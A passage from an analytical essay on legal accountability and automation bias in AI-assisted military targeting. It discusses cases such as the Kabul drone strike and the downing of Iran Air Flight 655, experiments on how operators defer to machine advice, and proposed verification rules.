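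After an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 staff and patients, American commanders disciplined sixteen people administratively. They brought no criminal charges because investigators had found that nobody involved knew the building was a hospital. *Targeting, the Law of War, and the UCMJ* objects that the investigators cited no authority for separating "human errors" from violations of the law of war. Nor did the lack of knowledge by itself rule out a trial, because, as John Sifton of Human Rights Watch noted, there were precedents for prosecuting recklessness or negligence, including under the American military code.

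### Whether the mistake must be reasonable

Heller holds that a soldier who genuinely mistakes a Red Cross ambulance for an enemy tank can't be convicted of a war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent. An opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post, which defends commanders against judgement by hindsight, says the law requires mistakes to be "reasonable under the circumstances".

Distinguishing the lawfulness of an attack from the attacker's criminal guilt resolves some of this disagreement. If an operator skips an easy check, the army may violate its duty to verify targets, and the state may be responsible for this even though the operator hasn't committed a war crime.

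Legal scholars still disagree about whether an operator who mistakes a civilian target for a military one can be guilty of a war crime. In 2014 separatists in eastern Ukraine shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 and killed all 298 people aboard, probably because they took it for a military transport. Heller called this murder under ordinary law but not a war crime. William Burke-White argued that even an accidental strike would be a war crime if the crew had skipped basic steps to identify the aircraft. A Dutch court later convicted three men of murder. An operator in a regular army normally has a soldier's immunity from ordinary murder charges, which the separatists lacked, so that operator's criminal liability may depend largely on whether such a mistake counts as a war crime.

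The Galić judges took a middle position. When a victim's status was in doubt, they required prosecutors to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

Heller's argument works best for someone who has no doubt. An operator who sees a label with a well-tested score of 0.87 can sincerely believe that the lorry carries rockets while knowing that there is a 13 per cent chance that it doesn't. That operator is aware of a risk, which is the core of recklessness. Software that displays such scores might therefore make a reckless killing easier to prove, because the log would record the risk that the operator was shown.

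Striking despite some doubt can't be reckless in itself, or almost every strike would be a crime. The risk must also be unjustified, and the certainty standard helps determine whether it was. If the commander's rule required 80 per cent certainty, an operator who struck at 87 per cent has a good defence, and the question becomes whether the commander should have set the figure higher.

Excusing every honest mistake also gives operators an incentive not to check further. An operator who asks for another look may learn something that raises doubt, and a strike after that could be reckless, so it is legally safer not to ask and to stay sincerely convinced. The incentive is stronger when a prosecution depends more on what the operator believed. An order to make a specific check removes most of this incentive, because skipping the check is itself the offence.

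### Whether a machine's label is a good enough reason

Filler compares trusting an algorithm without question to ordering artillery fire on an unverified report. The comparison is useful, but soldiers often have to act on reports they can't check themselves. Doing so is reasonable if they know how reliable the source has been in similar conditions. They don't know this about software that nobody has tested in the district, so they have less reason to trust its labels.

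The earlier example of the town shows how hard this can be to judge. If the developer supplied the mistaken false-alarm rate and the operator couldn't test it, the operator was wrong about the people on the list but hardly careless. Devitt (2022) would not blame misinformed people unless their own actions, such as skipping the briefing, kept them from being properly informed. To blame them, she also requires that they could have intervened. An operator who is given an hour to review 300 names has twelve seconds for each, and a court that punished this operator for poor verification would be punishing them for a time limit they were given.

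The fault may lie with someone else. Heller imagines an autonomous weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know about the flaw, but the programmer did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting, so involving many people may make it easier to find someone to hold responsible. But aiding a crime normally requires that somebody committed one, and the officer's ignorance seems to cause the same difficulty here as it does for command responsibility.

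Heller's stronger point is that an operator who keeps using a system after it has behaved unpredictably can hardly plead ignorance. An army should therefore tell operators promptly about every misidentification it discovers, so that they have less excuse for trusting the same kind of label again.

### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021 an American drone crew fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. Three days earlier an Islamic State bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. The crew and their commanders believed the Corolla carried explosives for another attack. They killed ten civilians, including seven children and the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American charity.

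Intelligence reports had warned of a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. The Americans followed Ahmadi's for about eight hours. He stopped at a building they associated with Islamic State, picked up and dropped off colleagues, and loaded containers into the car. They thought the containers held explosives, but he was bringing water home from his office. After the strike, officials cited a large second explosion as evidence of a bomb. Investigators later thought a propane tank was a more likely cause.

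On 17 September General Frank McKenzie, who headed US Central Command, called the strike a "tragic mistake". Verdict's *A Tragic Mistake* (2021) quotes him as saying his forces had acted in "earnest belief", with "reasonable certainty" of an imminent threat.

The cameras worked, but people misinterpreted what they saw, and nobody has blamed a targeting algorithm. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how such mistakes can make observers nearly certain. Suppose that one white Corolla in 1,000 was the bomber's, and that observers saw four suspicious things, each only twice as likely if the driver was a bomber. Assuming the clues are independent, together they raise the odds sixteenfold, to a probability of about 1.6 per cent. If the observers treat each clue as ten times as likely for a bomber, they end up 91 per cent sure. A few more hours of watching would have made these observers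 even more certain.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021. He found no violation of law, including the law of war, and called the strike an honest mistake. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already thinks). The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, although Said thought viewers could easily have missed the child at the time.

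Said left decisions about discipline to the commanders. McKenzie and General Richard Clarke of Special Operations Command recommended no punishment, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice in December. McKenzie had publicly taken responsibility for the strike, so he was advising on penalties for a failure in his own command. In January 2023 Azmat Khan reported in the *New York Times* that military analysts had seen signs of civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and had concluded within about three hours that at least three children were dead. Officials kept defending the strike for more than two weeks.

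A "reasonable certainty" rule would not have stopped the strike, because the people involved thought they were reasonably certain. A presumption of civilian status would probably have failed for the same reason. A rule requiring a second source might have worked, but only if the second source had to provide evidence about this particular driver. Otherwise the warning about a white Corolla would have looked like confirmation.

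A ban on strikes in residential courtyards would have prevented this strike whatever anyone believed, but it would also have prevented a strike on a real bomber who used the same courtyard before driving to a crowded airport. Said recommended putting someone in the strike cell whose job was to challenge the others' conclusions. Nobody knows whether this would have saved Ahmadi, but it seems the most promising remedy for this particular error, especially if the challenger sees the video before hearing what everyone else thinks it shows.

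The threat of prosecution would probably have added little. The crew thought they were preventing a massacre, and probably feared being blamed for a second bombing at least as much as being blamed for a wrongful strike.

### Experiments on accountability

Psychologists have tested whether people check a machine more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports the best-known experiment. Students did a simulated flight task, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map, and an automated aid told them when to respond. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always right.

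When the aid failed to announce an event, students who missed the event made an "omission" error. When it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, students who followed the instruction made a "commission" error. An operator who strikes a lorry full of drainpipes because the software labelled it a launcher also makes a commission error.

In the 2000 experiment, the researchers told some students that they would have to justify some aspect of their performance. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Those who had to justify their response speed or their performance on the joystick task did not see the same benefit. This matters for armies because a commander who asks operators only how many targets they cleared in a shift is holding them to account for speed.

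Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights, and found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. But pilots who said they already felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This result is a correlation, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to report feeling accountable.

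One possible explanation is that pilots already care, while students in a laboratory have little reason to care until someone holds them to account. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern in research on automation bias, with much weaker or no evidence of the bias when experts did tasks that matched their real work. If this explanation is right, threatening conscientious operators with an inquiry may achieve little, though it could still help with bored or indifferent ones.

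Nobody appears to have repeated the 2000 experiment exactly. The closest later test is Shah and Bliss (2017), *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?* In it, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable. That fits the earlier finding, although 52 students is a small sample to divide between several conditions. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins still thinks it unclear how far research on accountability applies to people working with machines, as most of it is about dealings between people.

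Telling people about a machine's errors may make them more careful than reminding them of their duty does. In a study where people chose job applicants using a computer dashboard, those told about the system's errors checked its output more, but those told about their own responsibility didn't.

The experiments tested the effect of having to explain oneself, which is much milder than punishment. None of the participants faced prosecution, a reprimand or the loss of a job, so the results can't show how an operator would act under the threat of a court martial. An army could introduce this kind of accountability with few resources by having operators explain a random sample of their approvals each week to someone outside the unit.

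### Who gets the blame

Many people worry that operators will be less careful if they can share the blame with a machine. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warned early on that decision aids could weaken users' sense of moral responsibility. Filler thinks leaders are at risk too. He calls AI a "moral car wash" that can make violence feel technically authorised instead of personally owned.

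Targeting already spreads blame widely without AI. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) repeats Hathaway and Khan's description of how this happens. The person who estimates casualties feels the commander pushed for a low number, the commander relied on what looked like good information, and each can blame the target file. In Kunduz, the gunship's crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters about a minute before firing. The hospital was on the headquarters' no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match.

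The opposite worry is that operators will get too much of the blame. Bo notes that as airliners became more automated, pilots were still held responsible for accidents, even though they controlled less of the flight. Devitt expects the same in war, with operators as "moral crumple zones" who are punished while the people who built or bought the system escape. Courts haven't settled the matter, and when Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system.

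Surveys of the American public give some support to the first worry. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments with a representative sample. They varied how autonomous a weapon system was and asked how much people blamed the drone operator after a mistake killed civilians. People blamed the operator less when the system was more autonomous.

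This is consistent with the aviation cases, because people may blame an operator less than they would have without the machine but still more than they blame anyone else. It also doesn't show that operators behave differently. The public's leniency could weaken restraint only if operators expected it and cared about it more than about a commander's opinion.

### Shared blame and fear of punishment

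Critics of harsh penalties expect frightened operators to act slowly, refer every decision to their superiors, or do whatever the machine recommends because agreement is easier to defend. People who worry about shared blame expect it to make operators careless. These effects can combine, as the threshold formula shows when the losses in it are the operator's own penalties instead of other people's lives.

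Suppose an operator receives a penalty of 4 for being wrong alone and 2 for being wrong along with the machine, whether the error is a wrongful engagement or a missed threat. When the software recommends a strike, the penalty is therefore 2 for a wrongful engagement and 4 for a missed threat. A self-interested operator will then strike if the probability that the target is lawful exceeds 2 / (2 + 4), or 33 per cent. When the software recommends holding fire, the penalties swap and the threshold rises to 67 per cent. If the probability is between those figures, the operator does what the machine recommends. If agreeing with the machine did not reduce the penalty, the threshold would be 50 per cent in both cases.

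Multiplying every penalty by ten changes none of these thresholds, because they depend only on the ratio between penalties. Harsher punishment might still make operators check more, since a check that prevents a mistake is worth more to them. But it won't make them defer less to the machine as long as agreeing with it still reduces the penalty for a mistake. To get this operator to demand 80 per cent certainty when the software recommends a strike, the army would have to raise the penalty for a wrongful engagement from 2 to 16.

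Real operators care about more than penalties, and researchers don't appear to have tested these predictions on people facing military punishment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a related randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. An operator who can approve a target with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it has a reason to approve it, even without considering blame.

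Caution can also get people killed. Filler argues that a commander who refuses a tool that would reduce civilian harm, only to avoid blame for using it, accepts avoidable deaths. An operator who refers a genuine threat to a superior and waits may likewise leave people to die while keeping a clean record. An army that punishes only wrongful engagements gives operators a strong incentive to do this.

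Hathaway, sole author of the reform proposals in her article with Khan, doubts that punishing more individuals would prevent errors caused by faulty systems. She would put more weight on the state's legal duty to correct the causes of recurring errors. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) goes further for weapons that can rewrite their own rules after deployment, and proposes treating them as agents of the state that fields them. Either approach would let victims hold the state responsible when no operator was at fault, though a claim against the government may put little pressure on an operator.

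Bo expects criminal law to move towards punishing omissions, because people who supervise machines will mostly do harm by failing to step in. The fairest version of such a law would punish operators for skipping a check that the rule specified and the schedule allowed time for. It would not punish an operator who made the check and was still wrong, or one who held fire because the result was unclear. The penalty would be the same whether or not the operator agreed with the machine.

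The weakness of this approach is that operators can open the ground team's report just so the log shows they did, then approve the strike without reading it. Supervisors could catch some of this by occasionally including a report that contradicts the software in a training session and seeing who notices.

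## Operators who receive wrong advice: what the experiments found

Even an operator who reads every report carefully can abandon a correct judgement because the software gives a different answer, or keep a mistaken one when the software is right. Researchers have measured how often people do this in a few simulated military tasks. In one experiment the software's input had no detectable effect, while in another people deferred to it about two-thirds of the time. The difference seems to depend largely on how much people could see for themselves.

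### Future officers identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues ran the closest test so far of automation bias among future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point took part for a little course credit. The comparison group was 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained for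 these conditions or as still in testing.

The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice:

| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice, as the study counts it | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
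| Followed wrong advice, adjusted, in trials with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent figures understate how often operators followed wrong advice, because they appear to count every easier trial with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. Dividing the cadets' 20 errors by the roughly 258 trials with wrong advice gives 7.8 per cent, and the same calculation for the civilians gives 18 per cent. The adjusted figures are close to these. They come from a statistical model of the wrong-advice trials alone, which also allows for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. The adjusted figures are the better guide to how often operators will follow a bad recommendation, with a margin of error of roughly 4 to 12 per cent for the cadets and 15 to 21 per cent for the civilians.

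The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to make sense of. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, 229 rejections would mean that the cadets refused correct advice almost nine times in ten, which they almost certainly didn't. The count seems to include everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, and many of them had been right from the start and agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

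The practice scores allow a rough correction. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right and civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers in the test were about as accurate, the rates among people who actually disagreed with the AI would be:

| Estimate | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right at first, then gave way to wrong advice | 10% | 35% |
| Wrong at first, then refused correct advice | 51% | 80% |

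These are estimates, and the test was harder than the practice. If the cadets' accuracy fell to 65 per cent under time pressure, they refused correct advice about two-thirds of the time instead of half. Even so, the cadets may well have been better than the civilians at both taking good advice and resisting bad advice, which the nearly identical 44 and 45 per cent figures would not show. Both groups refused good advice more readily than they accepted bad advice, which fits Kahn and colleagues' finding that algorithm aversion was the more common error.

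### What the cadets' advantage might come from

When there are only two possible answers, 52 per cent is barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by deferring to an adviser, so part of the civilians' "bias" may have been a sensible response to not knowing. The cadets had more to lose by changing their answers. A gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

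The samples were also taken three years apart, and attitudes to AI advice may have changed a good deal between 2022 and 2025, as chatbots became everyday tools. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the task is the same and doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the aircraft, but it may not be true of responses to AI advice. The cadets were all American and mostly men, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

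Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including West Point's teaching about AI, explains the difference between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets did know more about AI. But in the statistical model, a person's background in AI had no detectable effect on whether they followed wrong advice, so the cadets' results may have another explanation, such as practice in making decisions or a habit of taking tests seriously.

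An earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), used the same task with 9,000 adults, the larger sample from which the 702 civilians came. People with almost no background in AI changed their answers least often after AI advice. Reliance was higher among those with a little more knowledge and experience, and peaked around the middle of the range. A one-day introduction to AI could therefore make operators trust it more without improving their judgement, so an army that gives one should test them afterwards.

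The description of how well the adviser had been tested affected cadets more than civilians. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. For civilians, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Cadets made almost no distinction between human and AI advisers, so they were responding to the claim about testing.

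In real operations, it would usually be right to trust an "extensively tested" adviser more. But in the experiment that adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets' extra trust was unwarranted. Telling operators about test results can shift their trust as intended, but it helps only if the results hold where the operators are working. In the earlier example of the town, the mistaken false-alarm rate would have misled a conscientious cadet more than an indifferent civilian.

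### A remote gun and a label on the screen

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of an experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each cadet played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The cadets watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared and eventually produced an object. The object was a rifle or a camera in one set of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. The cadets could click to shoot or let the clip run out. Their orders required "positive identification of hostile intent" before opening fire, and the briefing warned them that local civilians also carried weapons.

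Some clips carried labels that imitated those of Athena AI, a commercial product that draws a box around an object and names it. A label could be right, wrong or absent. The first 54 cadets saw clear footage. When the labels seemed to have no effect, the researchers suspected that the objects were too easy to recognise, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets. The share of correct decisions was:

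| Label | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The paper attributes these rates to the rifle-and-camera clips, but they average out to its overall rates for both sets.)

None of the differences between labels was statistically significant, and in the blurred footage cadets did best with wrong labels, probably by chance. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer two explanations in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter account of the same experiment. The briefing had told cadets that labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them altogether. People also tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool.

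The sample was too small to show a modest effect, with about 216 decisions for each kind of label in clear footage and 108 in blurred footage. Assuming the decisions are independent, the true advantage of right labels over wrong ones could plausibly be anything from minus 5 to plus 10 percentage points in clear footage, and from about minus 15 to plus 9 in blurred footage. If wrong labels misled the Australians as often as wrong advice misled the West Point cadets, in roughly 8 trials out of 100, accuracy would fall by no more than 8 points, and this experiment could easily have missed that. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the Australian paper goes too far in suggesting that some of the ethical worry about such labels is "not warranted".

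### The people holding cameras

Cadets often shot people who were holding a camera, a more troubling result that has little to do with AI. For a person in military clothing with a wrong label on the screen, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent if the object was a rifle but only 32 per cent if it was a camera. In blurred footage, the camera figure fell to 20 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the camera's unusual shape, and chose the camera because soldiers meet unfamiliar objects in war. Cadets did much better with the phone, at 86 per cent in clear footage and 74 per cent in blurred.

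The paper nevertheless describes the cadets as hesitant to shoot, because their scores for the clear clips were 96.1 per cent correct for withholding fire and 68.9 per cent correct for shooting. Those numbers fit the overall score only if they are shares of the decisions that cadets made, in which case they suggest that cadets were too ready to shoot. Cadets were nearly always right when they held fire, but almost a third of their shots were at someone who posed no threat. In blurred footage it was more than a third.

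The cadets had been given a rule that forbade these shots. It didn't prevent them because it was belief-dependent, and a cadet who mistook the camera for a weapon also believed that he had positively identified hostile intent. After each clip, most cadets told the researchers they felt they had made the right decision, even when they had been wrong. They made more mistakes with blurred footage than with clear footage, yet they were more confident. A certainty standard based on how sure an operator feels would have authorised many of these shots.

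Cadets reported a larger effect from the labels than appeared in the results. When the footage was blurred and the labels were wrong, cadets reported a negative effect on the decision in 45 per cent of responses and a positive effect in 22 per cent. Many said that they stopped trusting the AI once they noticed a mistake, even when later labels were correct. An operator who reacts this way to a system that is right 95 per cent of the time will disregard a lot of correct information after a single mistake.

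### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people deferred far more. The first had 135 participants from a university and the second 423 online. They played drone operators, and the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

In each of 12 trials, the participant saw eight greyscale images for about two-thirds of a second each. Half carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed with the identification. The participant could change it before choosing whether to fire a missile.

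The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and it disagreed at random half the time. Participants still reversed their decision about killing in 61.9 per cent of the cases where it disagreed in the first experiment, and 66.7 per cent in the second. The share of targets they identified correctly fell from 72 per cent on their own to 54 per cent after the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65 per cent to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing, in the second.

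Putting the robot in the room rather than on a screen made no difference to people's choices, and a talkative, humanlike machine was only slightly more persuasive than a plain one that displayed text. Participants showed some restraint, in that those who had first identified civilians were less likely to reverse their identification than those who had first identified enemies.

Reversing made sense because participants believed the robot was better at the task than they were. In the second experiment they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Their mistake was to think the robot competent without any evidence. Nobody told them how often it had been right, and the task never revealed the correct answers.

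### Why the results differ

The experiments varied in several ways at once:

| | West Point | Australia | Holbrook and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence about the target | Enough to identify the aircraft in easier rounds | The person and object, sometimes blurred | An image whose marking had vanished |
| Feedback on accuracy | During practice | None, but cadets could spot bad labels | None |
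| What people knew about the adviser | Well tested or still in testing | Labels could be wrong | The robot called itself fallible |
| Participants | Cadets and young civilians | Cadets | Students and online volunteers |
| Stakes in the story | Friend or enemy aircraft | Colleagues under threat | Possible deaths of children |

Part of the apparent gap comes from how the studies counted cases. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases where the robot disagreed with the participant, while the West Point rates also include people whose wrong answer the AI had endorsed. By the rough estimate above, the young civilians in the West Point comparison gave way in about 35 per cent of disagreements with a mistaken AI, which is closer to Holbrook's 60-odd per cent than the published 18 per cent is.

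How well participants could see the evidence probably explains the remaining difference. A West Point cadet could compare a wing tip with the guide, and an Australian participant could watch a hand come up holding something. Holbrook's participants could check the robot's advice only against a fading memory. Those who changed their answers to match the robot's had also been less sure of their first answer. In the first experiment, their confidence was 49 on a 100-point scale, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers. The larger aircraft study supports this explanation only weakly, because harder images raised the share of people who changed their answers after AI advice by only three or four percentage points.

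Training may matter too, but Holbrook and colleagues had no trained group, so their experiments can't show how much. Feedback probably lets people notice a bad adviser, as the Australians did when they spotted wrong labels. High stakes don't seem to protect much against deference, since people deferred most in the experiment with the gravest scenario. But no one in these studies could actually kill anybody, and none of the studies compared high stakes with low ones.

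A rule may therefore need to protect the same operator differently in different jobs. Watching a lorry on live video resembles the Australian task, where the main danger was the operator's own misreading. Reviewing a ranked list of suspected fighters is more like Holbrook's task. A photograph doesn't show whether a man belongs to an armed group, and the operator rarely learns whether last week's names were right. Findings that cadets resist bad advice about aircraft are not grounds for confidence that operators would resist bad advice from such a list.

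The advice in all of these experiments was also wrong far more often than an army would tolerate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varies. Operators of a good system have little reason to keep checking it, so they are more likely to miss its rare mistakes. Operators in the field could therefore be more likely to accept wrong advice than the participants in these experiments were.

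### When there is no fact to check

Advice can also change how much an operator thinks civilian lives should count. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American military cadets work with an adviser for three months in a realistic command exercise. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war, on a five-point scale from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians.

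After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians, 48 per cent of the cadets changed their answer. The robot and human advisers were about equally persuasive. The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians at the soldiers' expense, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. Only about half of the 30 returned to their original answer.

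No group answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes in answers may reflect second thoughts. Still, cadets in this study changed their answers much more readily than those who identified aircraft, perhaps because they had no visible feature, such as a wing tip, to check. Commanders who have decided how much risk to civilians to accept should put that decision in the rule, and designers should keep the software from recommending a different trade-off during a strike.

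### What happened aboard the USS Vincennes

The downing of Iran Air Flight 655 is the best-known example of the opposite error. The official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), supports the claim that the ship's Aegis system collected accurate data about the flight and that the crew misread or ignored important parts of it. This is a narrower claim than Kahn and colleagues make in their account, in which the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the inquiry that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that this remained a matter for human judgement.

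The ship was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats when the airliner took off from an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. A crewman checking transponder signals saw a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code probably came from another aircraft, perhaps one on the ground, because his equipment was still pointed at the area around the airfield. He announced an F-14, and another operator attached that label to the track on the large display. The main system never recorded the military code for the airliner, only a different code that airliners also use.

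As the airliner approached, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending and speeding up, as an attacker might. The recorded data show it climbing steadily to nearly 13,000 feet. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the report without looking. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Earlier, an officer had told him that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and he had raised a hand in acknowledgment.

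Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment". They thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. Crowe was less sure, because an aircraft at that height could still have attacked and this one hadn't answered any warnings.

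The crew therefore relied too much on one machine reading and too little on another. A general instruction to trust the system more would have been ambiguous, because the F-14 label was also on the system's display. A narrower instruction, "read the altitude from your console before you report it", would have exposed the mistake in a few seconds. The captain's large screens also made the error easier to make, because they could not show altitude. Crowe recommended looking at ways to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

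The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was also watching the aircraft and judged that it was no threat, partly because of its course and lack of radar emissions. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as an Iranian airliner. That assessment does not seem to have reached the Vincennes in time to matter. A majority count would have favoured the wrong answer, because four watchstanders aboard the Vincennes believed that the aircraft was descending. Crowe noted that they may not have reached that belief independently.

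The starting assumption also favoured firing. The ship had classified the track as "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone mentioned an F-14. Crowe told reporters that the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to rule out an attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. If the crew had presumed the aircraft was civilian, he would have needed evidence that it was a fighter before firing. But a captain who believes a missile may be minutes away will be reluctant to wait for that evidence, and some threats are real, so the presumption alone might not have saved the passengers.

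### The beliefs a rule has to guard against

Two of these errors concern the machine. Holbrook's participants thought it competent without evidence, and the Australian participants stopped trusting it after one mistake. A general instruction to trust the software, or to be sceptical of it, makes one of these errors worse. A rule should instead tell operators how often this kind of label has been right in this area, and which readings they must check for themselves.

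Operators also misread targets on their own, and feel certain while they do it. They have mistaken cameras for weapons, and believed that Flight 655 was descending when it was climbing. A rule can guard against this by requiring an observation that another person could confirm, such as "the object has a barrel and he is pointing it at someone", rather than the operator's certainty.

Finally, operators may mistake repetition for confirmation. The F-14 label spread through the ship from a single stray signal. Target files should therefore record where each judgement came from and whether the person who made it had already seen the software's label.

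### Safeguards with some evidence behind them

The evidence for **training** is promising but indirect. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians, but they weren't randomly assigned to military education, and their knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain the difference. Practice at the identification task may help as much as lessons about AI, because people who can recognise the target have less need to defer. In the 9,000-person study, participants who did better during practice were slightly less likely to change their answers.

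In the aircraft experiment, stated test results affected how far cadets trusted an adviser. In the study of job applicants in the previous section, people checked more after hearing about a system's errors, which also supports giving operators this information. None of these experiments tested whether giving operators accurate, local error rates reduces wrongful engagements. Updating the rates after every confirmed hit and mistake might also stop operators from abandoning a good system after its first visible error, but this too needs testing.

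**Independent verification before the label appears** has the best rationale, but its evidence comes mostly from civilian work. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which "cognitive forcing" reduced overtrust. Cognitive forcing methods include delaying the advice so that people think first, or showing it only on request.

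But simply answering first isn't enough. Holbrook's participants committed themselves to an answer and a confidence rating before the robot spoke, and most still gave way. Their first answer was an impression that they had no means of checking. The West Point participants also answered first, and none of these studies included a group that saw the advice before answering, so the experiments can't show how much the order helps. A workable rule has to say what counts as verification and what happens when the operator and the software disagree:

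> Before you open the software's label, record what the object is and what you can see that shows it. If the label disagrees, do not approve the strike until someone who has seen neither answer has looked at the target.

This rule treats the two errors alike, because neither the operator nor the software automatically wins a disagreement. It would do little for the person with the camera if the operator and the software both mistook the camera for a weapon. It would also need an exception for immediate attacks that leave no time for another look, and the Vincennes crew would surely have invoked that exception. For a list of names, the operator has nothing to record before seeing the label, so verification has to come from an independent second source.

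## How to test a rule in an experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies both the basis of a rule and whether the AI's advice is right. Researchers have studied these separately. Bell gave Australian soldiers legal and moral objections to a strike on a man known for certain to be the bomb-maker. Kahn and colleagues gave West Point cadets wrong AI advice but no rule about when to act on it.

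A much larger study of military personnel leaves the same gap. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system. Their two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

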